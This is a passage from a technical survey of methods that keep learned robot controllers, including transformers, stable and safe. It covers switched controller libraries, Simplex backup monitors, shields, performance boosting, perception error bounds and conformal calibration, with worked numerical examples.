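| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
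| Combined, with wind of 1.5 m/s | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The result in the 60 ms delay row can't be attributed to shared certificates alone, because the second library also spanned a wider range of gains, and aggressive gains tolerate delay badly even without switching. With a delay of 100 ms, no policy was safe. Learning brought a modest benefit. In nominal flights, the DQN reduced the hovering error by about 18% compared with the fixed controller, but in wind it missed the deadline more often.

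In an earlier paper, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, the same group (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) overlooked the switching problem. They gave each set of gains its own matrix P and claimed safety for every sequence of choices, which does not follow, as A1 and A2 illustrate. Their simulations did not reveal the problem. A policy that chose at random switched 987 times per flight on average, and all 40 of its flights were safe. The later paper fills the gap in the proof by using a shared P.

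### Handing over to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture needs only one certified controller, the backup, whereas a shared certificate requires every option to be certified. A monitor decides at each step whether to use the backup or let the transformer control the robot directly. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The backup can be much less capable than the transformer, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two need not offer the same functions. A backup that only stops the robot is enough if stopping is safe.

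The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Take the robot with inertia, which can slow down by at most 1 m/s². Its backup brakes as hard as possible until the robot stands still. From speed v this takes v²/2 metres, so the backup succeeds from every state with

h ≥ v²/2.

These are the recoverable states. They form a forward invariant set under the backup because braking reduces the remaining margin and stopping distance by the same amount.

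The monitor must predict the state that the proposed command leads to, and allow the command only if that state is recoverable. If it waits until the current state is unrecoverable, it switches too late. At d = 1.05 m and full speed, for example, the margin of 0.55 m still exceeds the stopping distance of 0.5 m, so a monitor that checks only the current state leaves the transformer in control. If the transformer holds its speed, the robot is at 0.95 m one step later, and even the hardest braking stops it at 0.45 m. At 1.05 m, a monitor that predicts the next state would hand over at once, and the robot would stop at 0.55 m.

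The proof is another induction. If the current state is recoverable, either the proposed command leads to a recoverable state, or the monitor rejects it and the backup takes over from the current state, which it can handle. Every later state is therefore recoverable too.

Any delay in the switch adds to the distance. If τ is the longest time from one check until the backup can act after the next, the transformer may hold speed v only while

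h ≥ vτ + v²/2.

With τ = 0.1 s, full speed is permitted down to 1.1 m from the wall. If the hand-over takes another 0.2 s, the limit is 1.3 m. The transformer may request the backup earlier, for example in an unfamiliar scene, but it must not be able to postpone the switch.

For most machines, no short formula describes the recoverable states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, computed them in advance for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They divided the states into small cells and kept each cell from which a backup provably returns the robot to the path without breaking the 1 m limit. At run time, the monitor only looks up whether the predicted state lies in such a cell for some backup. The monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under a tenth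 of the control period.

Part of the safety case for this design is empirical. Predicting one step ahead is enough when the equations are exact, but the team used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead to predict on the real robot. Also, when the backup returns control, the algorithm applies the learned controller's first command without checking it. An engineer would have to add that check or prove that one unchecked command cannot take the robot out of the recoverable set.

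Using the Simplex layout does not by itself make a system provably safe. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) pairs a vision-language-action driving model with a rule-based planner from the driving simulator CARLA. The planner is conservative and has the true positions of other road users, but it would need its own safety proof before the combined system could have one.

### A theorem for an uncertified controller

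Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, prove how much a backup controller can achieve when the main controller may be unstable. Their plant is linear with Gaussian noise. A learned gain K1 controls it until the size of the state reaches a threshold M, and then a stabilising gain K0 takes over for t steps.

The theorem states that the long-run average cost, a weighted sum of the squared state and squared command, is finite for every K1. While K1 is in control, the state is smaller than M, so one step can enlarge it only by a known factor. Once the state passes M, K0 shrinks its own Lyapunov function at every step, apart from the noise. The bound on the cost grows with M². When K1 is stable, raising M reduces needless switches, and the cost they add falls roughly as exp(-cM²) for some constant c. The fallback time t also matters.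 In one simulation with M = 10, the state oscillated around the threshold when the fallback lasted one step, but settled after one switch when it lasted 30.

A finite average cost is a weaker guarantee than staying inside a safe set, since Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state past any limit. The theorem also covers only linear gains. To use the same argument for a transformer, an engineer would first have to bound how far one of its commands can move the state, for example by clipping the command.

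### Shields for discrete systems

Shielding applies the same reasoning to systems with finitely many states and actions, such as a robot that moves between the cells of a grid. A program takes a model of the possible moves and deletes the unsafe states. It then deletes every state where all actions could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a deleted state, which leaves at least one permitted action in every remaining state.

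If actions have random outcomes, this can rule out almost all of them. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) therefore limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their shield accepts a proposed action at step t only if the risk from taking it and then following a backup policy is below ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. They state that if the allowances ε_t add up to at most ε, and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 - ε, whatever policy proposes the actions.

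As worded, the condition appears slightly too weak. Suppose ε is 10% and the allowances for the first two steps are 6% and 3%. If every action in the first state carries a 9% risk, the shield uses the backup, which the condition permits. If the next state is otherwise safe but the model proposes an action with a 2% risk, the shield accepts it, and the total risk is about 10.8%. Requiring the backup's starting risk and all the allowances to total at most ε fixes this.

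The guarantee is strongest when the transition probabilities are known. In four such test environments, the shield met its safety target in three and missed it by less than the measurement error in the fourth, at 95.1% against a target of 96%. If the probabilities are estimated from data, the guarantee itself becomes probabilistic and requires many visits to every state and action. A version for video games and simulated robots uses a learned model of the environment, and its guarantee holds only if that model is accurate enough.

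### The cost of a shared certificate

A shared certificate limits which controllers the library can hold. In the second multicopter library, all 81 controllers were stable, but the search for a common P failed. Switching can still be safe when this search fails. Liberzon recounts a 1999 example by Dayawansa and Martin in which two linear controllers are stable under all switching but have no common quadratic Lyapunov function. In theory, every library that is uniformly stable under arbitrary switching has some common Lyapunov function, but no general procedure finds it.

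If an engineer finds no shared certificate, they can restrict the switching instead. For A1 and A2, holding each controller for at least two steps is enough, since the state is then zero. More generally, the proof can use a separate Lyapunov function for each controller and allow the value to jump at each switch. If the functions fall by 10% per step and a switch can at most double the value, seven steps between switches are enough, because 0.9⁷ × 2 is less than 1. Restricting where switches happen can also work. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes two linear controllers that are unstable under free switching but stable if each switch may occur only in a small region of the state space.

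Software outside the transformer has to enforce these limits by refusing any switch that comes too early or starts outside the permitted region. A late decision needs more care than with a shared certificate, because the state may have left that region while the transformer was computing. The software should check the state at the moment of the switch.

Even a large library restricts what the transformer can do. The 81 multicopter controllers differ only in how firmly they correct errors, so no choice among them steers the aircraft around an obstacle on its planned path. If the model adds its own continuous correction to the chosen controller's command, the shared certificate does not cover the result.

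## Adding a transformer to a controller without losing stability

Engineers who need motions that no controller in a library can produce often keep one trusted base controller and let a learned model add a correction to every command. In reinforcement learning, this is called residual learning. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *React to Surprises* that it usually comes with no guarantee of stability.

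The wall robot shows what can go wrong. Suppose its base controller, u = 2(d - 1), holds it one metre from the wall. Write e = d - 1 for its distance from that target, v for the model's correction to the speed, and w for any movement the plant equation misses. Then

e(next) = 0.8e - 0.1v + w.

Without a correction, e shrinks by a fifth at every step. If the learned model adds v = -3e, the equation becomes e(next) = 1.1e + w, and the error grows by 10% per step until the robot reaches its top speed. The error grows even though the correction is zero at the target and small near it, because the correction depends on the state and also changes it.

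### Stability as a property of signals

Lp stability describes whole signals rather than single steps. The p-norm of a sequence w is

‖w‖_p = (|w_0|^p + |w_1|^p + |w_2|^p + ...)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the p-norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The terms of a sequence with a finite p-norm must approach zero, because infinitely many terms above some fixed positive size would make the sum infinite.

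An operator turns one sequence into another. It is causal if its output at each step depends only on inputs up to that step. A causal operator is Lp-stable if it turns every input with a finite p-norm into an output with a finite p-norm. A control loop is stable in this sense if every disturbance with a finite p-norm leads to states and commands with finite p-norms. In such a loop, the robot settles if the disturbances fade. The starting state counts as the first disturbance, w_0, so the definition also covers a robot that starts away from its target.

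### Performance boosting

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, describe a way to add a learned correction that can't destabilise the loop. They call it performance boosting, and it has three steps:

1. Start from a plant that is already stable, on its own or with a base controller. Disturbances and corrections with finite norms must lead to states with finite norms.
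2. Run a copy of the plant model alongside the plant. At each step, the copy predicts the state from past states and commands. The measured state minus the prediction is the reconstructed disturbance ŵ.
3. Feed ŵ into an Lp-stable operator and add its output, v, to the command.

Control engineers call a design with such a copy internal model control. Suppose the wall robot has e = 0.5 m and no correction is active. The copy predicts e = 0.40 m for the next step. If the robot then measures 0.43 m, the difference of 0.03 m is the reconstructed disturbance. The operator receives this disturbance and the earlier ones, but not the 0.43 m measurement.

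If the model is exact, subtracting the prediction leaves the true disturbance w, regardless of earlier corrections. The correction therefore cannot influence its own input, so the loop through the learned model is open. Because the operator is Lp-stable, a disturbance with a finite norm produces a correction with a finite norm. The plant is also stable, so the disturbance and correction together produce a state with a finite norm. With v = -3ŵ instead of v = -3e, for example, the robot's error still shrinks by a fifth at every step, apart from the effect of the disturbances.

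With an exact model, performance boosting can also reproduce any causal controller that computes corrections from the state and keeps the loop stable. Under such a controller, each disturbance sequence leads to one correction sequence, and the map from the first to the second is Lp-stable because the loop is. This map can serve as the operator in step 3. The resulting controller and the original start in the same state and apply the same first correction, so they reach the same next state, and by induction they agree at every later step.

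An engineer can train the operator by ordinary gradient descent on almost any loss function, using recurrent or state-space networks that are Lp-stable for every setting of their weights. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* that a network of finite size may not be able to represent every stability-preserving controller, although every controller it can represent is stable. Training can also stop at any time without losing stability. Furieri and colleagues trained a correction that steers two simulated vehicles past obstacles and each other, and interrupted the training after 25%, 50% and 75%. The paths were not yet optimal, but the motion was stable each time.

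### Why context breaks the theorem

An operator that receives only disturbances cannot react to an image or an instruction, so it cannot use a transformer's main strengths. Even where the disturbances contain enough information, learning from them can be hard. For example, to imitate a simple rule that depends on the state, the operator would have to work out the state by simulating the plant internally (Massai, Messina and colleagues, 2026, *Context-Enriched Performance Boosting via Operator Decomposition*).

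Giving the operator the images, the instruction and the measured state as extra inputs would remedy this, but the stability guarantee would no longer hold. Images keep arriving and the instruction stays in force after the robot has settled, so these signals have infinite p-norms, and Lp stability does not bound an operator's output when its input has infinite norm. Adding the state as an input also closes the loop again, as with v = -3e.

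### Multiplying instead of adding

Massai and colleagues let the context multiply a stable signal. At each step t, the correction is

v_t = G_t r_t.

The vector r_t comes from an Lp-stable operator that receives only the reconstructed disturbance. The matrix G_t may depend on the disturbance and on any context up to step t, including the state. Its norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, must never exceed some number B.

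The stability proof needs one inequality, ‖v‖_p ≤ B‖r‖_p. By the definition of the matrix norm, at every step

‖v_t‖ = ‖G_t r_t‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖ ‖r_t‖ ≤ B‖r_t‖.

Raising both ends to the power p and summing over all steps gives

[sum over t of ‖v_t‖^p] ≤ B^p [sum over t of ‖r_t‖^p],

and taking the p-th root gives the inequality. The right-hand side is finite because r is the output of an Lp-stable operator whose input has a finite norm. The correction is causal because G_t and r_t use nothing from after step t. So v has a finite norm, and since the plant is stable, the state has one too.

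If the context includes the state, the plant again influences the correction. This feedback does not break stability, because r depends only on the disturbance and the bound on G_t holds for every context, including those produced by the robot's own motion.

Suppose r_t = 0.5^t. The squares add up to 1/(1 - 0.25) = 1.333, so the 2-norm is 1.155. If a transformer multiplies this signal by a factor between -3 and 3, the result has a 2-norm of at most 3.46, however erratically the factor changes. If the transformer instead adds a constant 0.01, each step contributes at least 0.0001 to the sum of squares, so the 2-norm is infinite. For the wall robot, a constant correction of 0.01 m/s moves the resting point by only 5 mm, but the robot no longer returns to its target. If the added term may depend on the state, the theorem does not rule out the growth seen with v = -3e.

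Massai and colleagues note that any neural network can supply the matrix if its output layer has a bounded activation function, such as tanh. They tested only a small conventional network, but the proof requires only that G_t be causal and bounded, so it also covers a transformer with any number of layers and any kind of attention. To produce a matrix with two rows and 16 columns, the transformer's final linear map would output 32 numbers, and the software would apply tanh to each and multiply the result by a constant. As with a safety filter, replacing the transformer requires no new proof as long as the bound stays the same.

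If the transformer is late, the controller can reuse the last matrix, which still satisfies the bound and depends only on past context. The transformer may also pick its matrix from a finite list, and the matrices in that list don't need a shared Lyapunov function. Alternating between A1 and A2 made the state grow because each matrix acted on the other's result, but here each matrix acts on r_t, which does not depend on earlier choices of matrix. The software should still check the transformer's output for NaN values, because tanh does not remove them.

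The drawback of this freedom is that the transformer's influence shrinks as r does. Suppose the robot has stood undisturbed at its target for a minute when someone tells it to back up to two metres. The transformer can triple or reverse r, but r is almost zero, so the robot stays where it is. To move it, the engineer has to let the instruction change the base controller's target, which needs its own analysis.

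### What the factorisation leaves out

Some stable corrections cannot be written as G_t r_t with a fixed bound on G_t. Massai and colleagues give the example of a controller that outputs a single 1 the first time its context signal is non-zero, like a robot that makes one small movement when somebody first speaks to it. The output has at most one non-zero term, so its p-norm never exceeds 1. But if the signal arrives at step T, G_T r_T must equal 1, and with ‖G_T‖ ≤ B this requires r_T to have size at least 1/B. Since T can be any step, r could never decay to zero.

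In a narrower setting, every suitable correction has this form. The disturbances must stay below a multiple of a fixed envelope with a finite p-norm, such as 1/(t + 1) for p = 2. For each disturbance, the correction must also stay below a single multiple of the envelope across all contexts. The proof takes the envelope as r and the correction divided by the envelope as G. Because this r does not depend on the disturbance, Massai and colleagues present the construction as an existence proof, not a design. It also does not establish whether a network of a given size can represent r and G.

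### The moving-gate experiment

To test the factorisation, Massai and colleagues simulated a robot that must reach a target on the far side of a wall. The wall has a gate 0.4 m wide that drifts sideways throughout the eight-second episode. A base controller already pulls the robot to the target but does not account for the gate. The simulated disturbance includes the random starting position, small noise and a few gusts, and fades to zero by the end of the episode.

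The context consists of nine numbers that describe the gate's position and recent motion, the robot's velocity, and the robot's position relative to the gate, the wall and the target. A state-space network turns the disturbance into 16 signals. A small conventional network turns the current disturbance and context into a 2-by-16 matrix with entries between -8 and 8.

The comparison includes two earlier designs that amount to special cases. MAD (magnitude and direction) computes a single magnitude signal from the disturbance and multiplies it by a bounded, context-dependent vector that sets the direction. rPB, originally a reference-tracking method, has one signal for each component of the command and scales each separately based on the context. Both received the full context, and all three context-aware designs had about the same number of trainable parameters. Another baseline received no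 context. The table shows the results of 4,096 test episodes, where success means passing through the gate and ending within 0.18 m of the target.

| Design | Factor that multiplies the stable signals | Success | Hit the wall | Control energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 2 × 16 matrix, disturbance only | 28.2% | 71.8% | 1.09 |
| rPB | Diagonal 2 × 2 matrix | 74.5% | 25.5% | 1.72 |
| MAD | One column of two numbers | 78.6% | 21.3% | 1.48 |
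| General factorisation | 2 × 16 matrix | 83.5% | 16.5% | 1.49 |

Most of the gain comes from information about the gate's location. The general design succeeded in 28.9% of runs when it received the robot's position and velocity but no information about the gate. It succeeded in 79.4% when it received only the gate's position, the robot's sideways distance from the gate and the distance to the wall. The lead of about five points over MAD is less certain, because the published results include only one figure per design and don't show how much it varies across repeated training runs.

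With every design, at least 99.8% of episodes ended at the target, including most of those in which the robot hit the wall. The simulation lets the robot continue after a collision, so the stability guarantee can hold even in an episode that should count as a failure.

### The Youla-REN

Performance boosting, as described so far, needs the full state at every step. The Youla-REN of Barbara and colleagues also works when sensors measure only part of the state. An observer estimates the state from past measurements and predicts the next measurement. The learned part takes the difference between the actual and predicted measurements as input. It is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a type of recurrent network with built-in stability. The design extends the Youla parametrisation, a classical description of all stabilising controllers for a linear plant.

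The Youla-REN is also designed for a different kind of stability, called contraction. A system is contracting if two copies that start in different states but receive the same inputs converge exponentially. The wall robot with its base controller is contracting because the gap between two copies shrinks by a fifth at every step.

Because contraction does not require signals to die out, known external inputs, such as a reference to follow, can go straight into the learned part and have a lasting effect. The bounded factor does not allow this. However, the learned part must itself be contracting and have a finite Lipschitz constant. An ordinary transformer has neither property by default, so it could not simply replace the REN. It could supply the external input, but only if that input does not depend on the plant. A transformer that reads only written instructions would qualify, but one that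 receives camera images of the robot would not, because it would close the feedback loop again.

The guarantee weakens when the plant is nonlinear, only partly measured and subject to unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues show that the loop may then no longer be contracting. It still has a contracting response to known inputs and a bounded response to unknown disturbances.

### Inexact models and lasting disturbances

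If the model copy is inexact, the reconstructed disturbance contains the model's error, which depends on the state and the command, so the correction influences its own input. Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop remains stable if the operator's gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal's norm, is below a limit that shrinks as the model error grows.

The factorisation makes this limit easier to meet. Since B is known, an engineer can reduce the gain of the operator that produces r and leave the transformer alone. The required reduction can be large, however. In the moving-gate experiment, the guaranteed bound on the matrix norm is 8√32, or about 45, so the gain from the disturbance to r would have to be about 45 times smaller than the limit. Furieri and colleagues ran their two vehicles 10% lighter and 10% heavier than in the model, and the motion stayed stable. They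 did not check the gain condition itself, which requires a bound on the model error that is hard to compute for nonlinear plants.

A proof for p = 2 does not cover disturbances that never fade. For example, if the floor carries the wall robot 1 cm too far at every step, the disturbance has an infinite 2-norm. The inequality for G_t r_t still holds if we use a signal's largest magnitude as its norm instead, but the proof then shows only that the robot's error stays bounded, not that it goes to zero.

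### Adding limits on the state and the command

Stability does not guarantee that the robot stays away from the wall, even with an exact model and fading disturbances. A correction that lasts only six steps has a finite p-norm, so the theorem allows it even if it drives the robot from 1.0 m to 0.4 m.

Applying a safety filter to the sum of the two commands would prevent this, and the filter's safety proof would still apply. But the filter also changes the command in response to the state, so the stability proof no longer covers the combined system. Furieri and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training loss for each violation of the barrier condition. In their test, the vehicles were not supposed to overshoot their targets vertically by more than 0.1. The penalty reduced the share of time in violation from 67.49% to 5.43%.

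Giacomelli and colleagues replace the penalty with a more systematic algorithm that alternates between two steps. One improves the network's weights by gradient descent, and the other moves copies of the simulated trajectories to the nearest trajectories that respect the limits. The next round of training then pulls the real trajectories towards these copies. Every intermediate controller is stable. In 50 test runs of a simulated robot with a speed limit, the total squared violation was 0.39, compared with 0.75 to 1,218 for the penalty method at seven different penalty weights. The robot was also more cautious, with a control cost of 470 against 242 for the smallest penalty weight. Some violations remained, and they do not claim a guarantee. Nobody has proved that the algorithm converges, and the Gaussian noise in the test has no upper limit.

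*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limits hold at every step. The method clips the correction to a fixed range and uses a base controller designed to tolerate any correction within it.

The wall robot can illustrate the idea. Suppose the floor can shift it by up to 1 cm per step in either direction, and its total speed must not exceed 1 m/s. Clip the correction to 0.45 m/s either way. If the robot is within 0.275 m of its target, then after one step its distance from the target is at most

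0.8 × 0.275 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.275 m.

The robot therefore never leaves this band and never comes closer than 0.725 m to the wall. The base controller commands at most 0.55 m/s inside the band, so the total speed stays within 1 m/s. A looser clip gives the learned model more freedom but leaves fewer states from which the guarantee holds. With a tighter clip of 0.2 m/s, a similar calculation allows the robot to start up to 0.4 m from the target, while with a clip above 0.45 m/s, no band works.

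Ravasio and colleagues do the same for nonlinear plants with many state variables, where the band becomes an ellipsoid. Their theorem assumes that

- a recurrent network of a particular form describes the plant,
- every disturbance lies within a known bound and the whole sequence has a finite p-norm,
- the controller has the state at every step,
- a set of matrix inequalities has a solution, which yields the base controller and the ellipsoid,
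- the plant starts inside the ellipsoid.

The inequalities may have no solution if the disturbances or the permitted corrections are too large. In a simulated plant that neutralises acid, the learned correction reduced deviations towards the acid side by 7.9% on average compared with a correction trained on ordinary tracking error. The base flow stayed within its limits. The recurrent network in this test was a model fitted to simulator data, so the proof applies to the simulated plant only if the disturbance bound also covers the fitting error.

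In this design, the clip alone keeps the state and command within their limits, whatever produces the correction. The finite norm makes the plant settle, and clipping keeps the norm finite because it never makes a component larger. A transformer could therefore supply the bounded matrix G_t, and both guarantees would hold under the assumptions above if the clip were applied to the product G_t r_t. Neither paper tests this combination.

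## Relying on a transformer to observe the state

A clipped correction is harmless only because the base controller receives accurate information about where the plant is. Many robots have cameras but no sensor that measures this directly, so a transformer may have to turn the images into the distances the controller needs, or identify which objects the robot must avoid. Its mistakes can break the proof because the filter then applies its safety rule to incorrect information. The AEGIS filter of Hu and colleagues depends on its perception stage in this way.

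### How much distance an error costs

Suppose the transformer reports a distance to the wall that may be too large by up to e. The filter subtracts 0.5 m from the report to get an estimated margin ĥ, which is at most h + e, and permits speeds up to 2ĥ. The robot may therefore drive at up to 2(h + e), and in the worst case

h(next) = h - 0.1 × 2(h + e) = 0.8h - 0.2e.

Adding e to both sides gives

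h(next) + e = 0.8(h + e).

So h + e obeys the barrier condition even though h does not. By the usual induction, h + e never becomes negative, so the robot can come at most e closer to the wall than allowed. With e = 0.05 m, the guaranteed distance is 0.45 m, as with the distance sensor that read 5 cm too long. With e = 0.5 m, the robot covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the wall at every step and touches it in the limit.

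A single bad image can make the robot break the half-metre limit. If the robot is at 0.55 m and the transformer estimates 0.95 m, the filter permits 0.9 m/s, and one step later the robot is at 0.46 m.

An engineer who knows e can restore the proof by subtracting it inside the filter:

u ≤ 2(ĥ - e).

Since ĥ - e never exceeds h, every command that passes this test also satisfies u ≤ 2h, and the original induction applies to the true distance. Subtracting e makes the robot stop farther from the wall. With e = 0.05 m, the robot stops at 0.55 m if the estimates are exact, and at 0.60 m if they are 5 cm too short. With e = 0.5 m, it may stop as far as 1.5 m from the wall.

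Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove the general result for plants that evolve continuously. Their filter evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and demands an extra margin of

ε(L1 + L2 + L3|u|),

where ε bounds the estimation error. The other constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. L1 belongs to the effect of the plant's own motion on h, L2 to the permitted rate of decrease, and L3 to the effect of the command. For the wall robot, L1 and L3 are zero and L2 is 2, which gives u ≤ 2(ĥ - e) again. When L3 is positive, larger commands need a larger margin, because the filter is unsure what they will do.

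The theorem assumes that the image is a fixed function of the state and determines the state uniquely. A blank wall that looks the same from 0.6 m and 1.0 m violates this, and so does lighting that changes while the robot stands still.

The extra margin can also leave the filter with no permitted command. When a cart approached the wall robot from behind, no speed was permitted once the two margins added up to less than 0.25 m. If the filter subtracts 5 cm from each estimated margin, this happens once the estimates add up to less than 0.35 m.

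All of this requires a value for e. An engineer can try to prove one from the network's weights, work out how large an error the controller tolerates, or estimate one from data.

### Verifying the network over a modelled set of images

A proof about the network has to cover a set of images, and describing that set is the hard part. Letting every pixel vary a little does not work, because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel.

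*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) derives the images from the state instead. The method splits a simulated scene into parts, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and specifies how each part moves in the picture as the state changes. If the first link's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the software bounds each pixel's value over that range. It passes these bounds through the network to get a range of commands, then uses the plant equations to get a range of next states. Repeating the calculation produces a set that contains every state the plant can reach after several steps.

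Their networks had six fully connected layers and computed commands directly from colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and swinging the two-link arm. The method produced useful bounds for several steps in each task, but these loosened with every step and tended to be looser for larger images. For the arm, bounding one set of full-size images took 26 seconds, so this is a check to run before deployment. The method assumes that the plant equations are exact and that the scene splits into known parts. Estornell and colleagues state that a real robot would also need a guarantee about the gap between simulated and real images.

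When nobody can write down how a scene changes with the state, a second network can generate the images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. One network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the image, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle. A generator network replaces the camera. It takes the aircraft's state and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The original camera images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. Together, the generator and the controller form a seven-layer feed-forward network.

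The team divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, approximated the network in each cell by a linear function plus an error allowance, and computed which cells could lead off the runway. With a controller that acts continuously, 84% of the cells were safe.

This result is not yet a complete proof. For about 80% of the cells, verification tools could not determine whether the error allowance was large enough, and most queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit. A few of the completed checks found errors about 5% beyond the allowance. After ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widened the allowance by 10%, 83% of the cells were still safe, but most of the checks remained undecided. Even a complete proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a puddle or an unusual shadow.

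Neither study used a transformer. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, so a verifier must also bound those products.

Testing at closely spaced states can avoid some of this work, provided that neither the camera image nor the network's output can change abruptly between them. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method that relies on such continuity assumptions. Suppose an engineer tests the wall robot's transformer every 2 cm and finds errors of at most 1 cm. Every distance in the tested range is then within 1 cm of a tested one. If the reported distance changes by at most 3 cm for each centimetre the robot moves, the error can grow by at most 4 cm between tested distances, so e = 0.05 m is a valid bound under the tested conditions. A standard transformer has no built-in limit on how fast its output can change,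 so the engineer would have to prove one.

### Computing reachable states under bounded error

Given an assumed error bound, one can also compute where the plant could end up if the error took its worst permitted value at every moment. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the plant, controller and state estimator as a single system whose only outside inputs are disturbances and estimation errors. It uses a grid of states to compute the set of states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure. The method needs no barrier function, but it checks one fixed controller and does not correct commands.

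Lin and colleagues also applied the method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centre line. A deep neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The calculation uses only the network's errors, so the architecture does not matter. They measured these errors on test images from a flight simulator and set bounds wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. Starting on the centre line, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds, or about 100 m, with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original steering gains were no longer safe, although some other gains were.

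The remaining 0.32% of errors were larger than the bound. With the same error distribution, a system that processes ten images a second would exceed the bound about twice a minute. The proof then no longer rules out the aircraft leaving the runway, although an occasional large error need not cause this, since the calculation assumes bad errors throughout.

In a second case study, a rover on the night side of the Moon estimates its position from camera images. With its headlights off, the bound on the position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and switching them on resets the error to zero. The calculation shows how long the rover can safely drive with the lights off. For comparison, the team also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the calculation had found, because random errors rarely all point in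 the same direction.

A growing error bound also works for a transformer that is too slow to process every frame. Suppose its estimate was within 5 cm when the camera took the image. The software can update the distance using the commands sent since then, but on the sloping floor each step adds up to 1 cm of uncertainty. If the estimate is a second old, the filter has to subtract 15 cm from the updated distance.

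### Calibrating on held-out data

Conformal prediction turns observed errors into a bound without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. For the wall robot, an engineer collects n images that were not used in training and whose true distances are known, then records how much the transformer overstates each distance. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up, as e, where α is the miss rate they accept. With 99 images and α = 0.1, for example, e is the 90th smallest error.

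A new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the calibration errors, so it is at most e with at least 90% probability. This argument requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but it applies to any transformer, regardless of architecture or size.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies conformal prediction to obstacle detection. The method uses a calibration set to construct regions that contain the true obstacle with probability at least 1 - α, where the designer chooses α, and passes these regions to a safety controller. Bounding regions can cover an error that no finite error bound e can, such as an obstacle that the network overlooks completely, because calibration counts an overlooked obstacle as a miss.

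The combined guarantee can be no stronger than the statistical bound. If the error stays within e for a whole run with probability 1 - δ, the filter's proof gives

P(safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 - δ.

With a 99% bound for single images, about 360 of the 36,000 images that the wall robot processes in an hour may have errors above the bound. To guarantee a full hour with 99% probability by adding up the risks of single images, the engineer would need a miss rate of 0.01/36,000 per image, and therefore at least 3.6 million calibration images. Calibrating on whole runs is more practical. If the engineer records 99 one-hour runs and takes the largest error in any of them as e, a new run stays within that bound with a probability of at least 99%.

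However, the calibration runs must come from the controller that will use the bound, because once the filter subtracts e, the robot stays farther from the wall and its camera records different images. One remedy is to sample rooms at random and record the worst error over every position in each room. The resulting bound covers any path through a new room of the same kind. The survey describes related work that samples the environment at random and adjusts the perception system so that a given controller completes its task.

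The guarantee on the bound's miss rate also averages over conditions. If 5% of the runs take place in the dark, the bound can miss 1% of the time overall but 20% of the time in the dark. The guarantee averages over calibration sets too, so an unlucky set can produce a bound that misses more often than α. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control* mentions a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set in use.

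Standard calibration also does not track errors that change over time, for instance when a lens gets dirty. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, therefore updates its error thresholds while the robot is running. However, its guarantee limits only the long-run share of misses, so a robot could meet a 1% limit and still have all its misses during one approach to the wall.

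Researchers already use conformal prediction with transformer-based models, but often to calibrate the models' choice of action. *CPNav* (2026), for example, calibrates the scores that a vision-language model gives to navigation actions. This can make the robot's decisions more reliable, but it does not provide the bound on state-estimation error that a safety filter needs.

### Language models that write the rules

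A language model can also define what counts as dangerous, by turning an instruction into a safe set or a barrier function. The proof then shows only that the robot obeys the rule the model wrote. If someone asks the wall robot to keep half a metre away and the model writes h = d - 0.05, the filter will enforce a distance of 5 cm and the proof will still hold.

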